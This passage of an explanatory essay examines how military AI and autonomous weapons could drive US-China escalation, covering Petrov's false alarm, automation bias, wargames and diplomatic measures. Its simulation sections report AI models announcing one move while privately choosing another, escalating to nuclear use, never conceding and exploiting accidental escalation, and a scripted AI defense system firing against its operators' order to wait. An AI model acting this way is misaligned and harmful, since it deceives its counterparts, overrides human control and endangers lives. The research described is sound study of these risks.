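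Such a war could become nuclear even if people kept complete control of the nuclear weapons. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation specialist, gave Keating an example. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. Battle-management software reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is a sensible way to destroy the target, but Chinese officers now have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the incoming missile is nuclear.

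Some new weapons are designed to shorten the time a defender has to respond. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons may leave them less than ten. These weapons are not much faster than older long-range missiles, but they use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around sensors, so the defender detects them later.

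James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment worries about AI that works as intended. If the United States used AI so much better than China that it was about to win a war over Taiwan quickly, he told Keating, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. A large enough technological lead could therefore make a war less likely, but more dangerous if one began.

### What Petrov knew

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Relations were bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard earlier that month. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected from clouds had in fact caused the false alarm.

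Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, which was a sound reason to doubt the alarm. A system that detects every real attack might still give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000, 100,000 such days should bring one attack and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only a 1 percent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 100. The same number of days would then bring 1,000 attacks and 99 false alarms, and an alarm would have a 91 percent chance of being real.

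Nearly all alarms are false in quiet times, but nearly all are real in a crisis, so an officer who always trusts or always dismisses them will often be wrong. Petrov also weighed the small number of missiles detected, which the system's assessment did not include. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would start with so few missiles, while false alarms usually look that way, the chance that the alarm is real falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent, even in a crisis.

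The Oko system did not use machine learning, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains why a modern replacement that did might still be unreliable. Engineers would have to train it on simulated data, since there are no records of real nuclear attacks, and an enemy might be able to deceive it. Its operators might also be less likely than Petrov to question it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too much and stop looking for its mistakes. Horowitz expects this bias to be strongest in the early period of excessive trust. Time pressure makes it worse, because people in a hurry rely on quick impressions.

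A person's approval is only as good as the information behind it. Requiring that approval is usually called having a human in the loop, and a guest on a Lawfare podcast asked what this means if all the information comes from AI. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. Petrov had one alarm to think about, whereas a commander today might have hundreds of recommendations, most of them correct.

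Something like this has already happened between the United States and China. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The report was "entirely false", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

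No autonomous weapon was involved in that incident, and people made every decision, so it is much better evidence of automation bias than of machine speed. Biddle's title is also somewhat overstated, since boarding one ship would have caused a serious crisis but not necessarily a war. Still, the mistake nearly led to armed action against a nuclear power when the two countries were not even in a confrontation.

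### Why governments may be more careful

The argument that autonomous systems will draw countries into war depends on governments allowing it. Horowitz points out that armed forces want systems that work, and a warning system that raises false alarms does not work. The American military tests its systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has been one of the main obstacles to adopting it. Leaders also want to control escalation themselves, so they have reason to refuse any system that would take that decision from them.

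The claim that leaders will keep control of the decision to use force is most convincing for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that no politician would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that autocrats are even less likely to share power than elected leaders. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. Published requests would probably leave out the most secret projects, but the finding fits what is known about how Xi governs.

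The Soviet Union set an awkward precedent during the Cold War when it built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Even Perimeter seems to have left the launch to people, though it automated the transfer of authority to them. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, automated nuclear threats made members of the British Parliament more willing to back down, which suggests another reason states might be tempted to build a similar system.

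The case for caution is weaker for conventional weapons. A ship under attack by 50 drones may need AI to decide which to shoot first, whereas nobody needs AI to decide within seconds whether to destroy a city. Commanders have good reason to give the ship's decision to software, as they already do with ships' defensive guns. Hegseth's strategy also makes it harder to rely on careful testing, because it treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

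Uncrewed weapons may calm a crisis because a state may be less angry about losing a drone than a crew. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone, which supports this idea. So does an incident from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

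But governments may take more risks with drones for the same reason. Suppose a clash has a 4 percent chance of escalating if it involves crewed aircraft and a 1 percent chance if it involves only drones. Replacing the aircraft with drones makes escalation less likely overall only if it leads to fewer than four times as many clashes. Drones that patrol constantly and that nobody minds losing could easily cause more clashes than that. The calming effect would also disappear if a drone killed people, as in the imagined clash near Taiwan.

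### People playing at war

No two great powers have fought each other with autonomous weapons, so researchers use wargames, in which people play the governments or commanders on each side of an invented conflict. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an early example, used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might affect deterrence in a conventional conflict. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

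Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve, which would be harder to do in reality because a rival cannot see the settings. RAND concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crews with machines might not look like a weaker commitment. It also expected machines to be worse than people at recognizing signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, if a ship slows down and turns its guns away, software trained to detect attacks may not register the signal.

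The RAND game is now six years old, and its players were imagining weapons that hardly existed. Jacquelyn Schneider runs games about AI and crises at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Keating played in one in the fall of 2025 with congressional staffers and China experts. His group played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising Xi during a standoff over Taiwan set in May 2026.

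In the scenario, the United States had announced a shipment of missiles to Taiwan, and China and the United States had both sent fleets to the area. The Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defenses of every ship in the fleet and respond to an attack faster than any human. Nobody had used it in combat, and in tests it was right 95 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get through 50 decisions without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time.

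The players turned the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired anyway, killing American service members. American politicians demanded retaliation, and US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy. The Chinese players received intelligence that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and stationing troops there.

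The malfunction seems to have been scripted, so the game isn't evidence of how often real systems would ignore their settings. It is more useful as evidence about people. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, and despite assurances that the system was reliable. This supports Horowitz's view of cautious leaders better than RAND's game does. But the players were Americans in the role of Chinese generals, and none of them would die if they waited too long to fire.

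### AI models playing at war

The most widely reported simulation had no human players. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which AI models led two fictional nuclear powers. Each of the three models played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a government's survival.

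On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its own intended move, and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked the actions by severity for his analysis, but the models saw only descriptions of them.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons against military targets. For each level, the table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached at least that level.

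| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 percent figure counts every action ranked at or above tactical use, including some threats. In one game Claude chose a "strategic nuclear threat" partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Some of the games in the total may therefore have involved only threats. In the one game that never reached this level, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going further than nuclear signaling, such as raising alert levels.

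After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated on its next move only 25 percent of the time. None of the models ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their moves.

Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move was told it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. GPT-5.2 had described one of those actions as "strictly limited to military targets". In other games, a model that had escalated by accident treated the accident as an advantage,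 because its opponent might now think it reckless. A government might likewise be slow to admit to a malfunction that had frightened its rival.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. When there was no time limit, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it reached the tactical level every time and won six of eight games. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a military that tested such a model in a slow crisis could badly misjudge the advice the model would give in a fast one.

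The rules help explain why the games became so violent. The side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and gaining enough of it won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but one side could still win no matter how many cities had been destroyed, unless both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. In the bargaining model, this is like leaving out most of *a* and *b*, the losses from fighting. Nuclear deterrence depends on those losses, so its failure is not surprising.

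The models were probably more aggressive than people would have been, even allowing for the rules. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive. Schneider has found that popular chatbots also escalate readily in her games, although Keating notes that other researchers have got less escalatory advice by changing the instructions.

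### From games to governments

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, wargames produce data about people. Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview, and how they reach a decision can be as informative as the decision itself. Games between language models provide no such data. They can be repeated thousands of times, which human games cannot, but repeating them only gives a more precise measure of how the models behave.

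League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own simulated nuclear crisis between AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows why such models escalate. The cause could be the game's rules, the models' instructions, or the many books about nuclear strategy in their training data. Without knowing the cause, researchers cannot tell which results would carry over to a real crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise finds that games between models offer limited insight into real escalation.

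Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and newer models have since superseded the three he tested. His results matter more for the use of models as advisers. Keating reports that the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. If a model's advice never includes a concession, a leader may forget that one is possible, and the leader's staff may be using the same model.

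These games can reveal ways a war might start that planners had overlooked, such as a system firing when its operators have told it to wait, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability of a war. RAND's players used autonomy to show resolve, while the groups in the Hoover game refused to let machines decide when to fire. With so few games, this difference could be due to the scenarios, the years between the games, or simply who played.

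### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the United States and China had agreed on a limit to military AI, though according to AI Frontiers, it was easy to reach because neither leader would ever have considered giving up that control. The statement does not address the likelier dangers, which come from the software used to tell leaders whether an attack is under way and from drones that might start a conventional war.

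The broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, endorsed by sixty countries, asks them to test their systems properly and to be able to switch off any that do not work as intended. But it is not binding, and China did not join when the United States launched it in 2023. The declaration may make American drones safer without giving Washington any information about Chinese ones.

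Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would give countries a forum for sharing information about how they deploy weapons that use machine learning. He models it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. That agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals for captains to use, and had the two navies meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong, but it did not limit the size of either navy.

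A version for drones could require them to keep a certain distance from crewed ships, or to broadcast a signal when they lose contact with their operators. Either rule might have saved the drifting drone in the imagined clash near Taiwan. Distance rules are also easier to verify than rules about software, because a rival can see whether drones keep their distance but cannot inspect their code.

The newest measures come from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American account, which announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super Intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to the Chinese account, the two countries could continue their dialogue and AI must stay under human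 control. The American account also promised an exchange by November 2026. It had not taken place when Lonergan wrote on November 6, and it is unclear whether it has since.

Lonergan treats these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and lower the risk of unintended war by helping rivals understand each other better. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power, or let either country check what the other was doing.

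Such measures can still prevent a war, at least in theory. In the earlier example, two rivals share something worth 1,000. If a clash between drones convinces one that there is a 40 percent chance the other is about to attack, waiting is worth 440 to it and attacking first is worth 450, so it attacks. If a call through the incident channel then lowers its estimate to 20 percent, waiting is worth 470 and it holds back, even though neither side has given up any weapons and the military balance has not changed.

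But the other side has to believe the caller, and a government that had ordered the attack would also say that its drones had malfunctioned. An apology would be more convincing if the caller immediately pulled back its remaining drones or handed over their sensor records in a format agreed beforehand. The two sides could settle such details in regular meetings before a crisis, which may be a better use of the new dialogue than exchanging general views about risk.

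A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers and China refused. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened them both. Chinese leaders, by contrast, have often seemed to regard such channels as a reward for good relations, and may see some benefit in leaving American commanders unsure what will happen if they sail too close.

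Even a perfect channel would be too slow for the first minute of a flash war and could help only afterward, when leaders were deciding whether to retaliate. The published description also leaves unclear whether a drone that fires by mistake would count as an "SI incident", or whether the term is meant for events such as cyberattacks by AI systems.

More ambitious agreements look unlikely for now. Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations' disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He suggested that the United States and China agree not to cross certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Such an agreement would limit weapons, but each country would have to trust the other's account of its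 own software.

Calls and meetings can do least to ease the fear of being overtaken. In the example of preventive war, the challenger had judged the situation correctly and still attacked. If the Chinese government expected American drones to end its hopes for Taiwan within a few years, it would not be reassured to hear that the drones were working properly.
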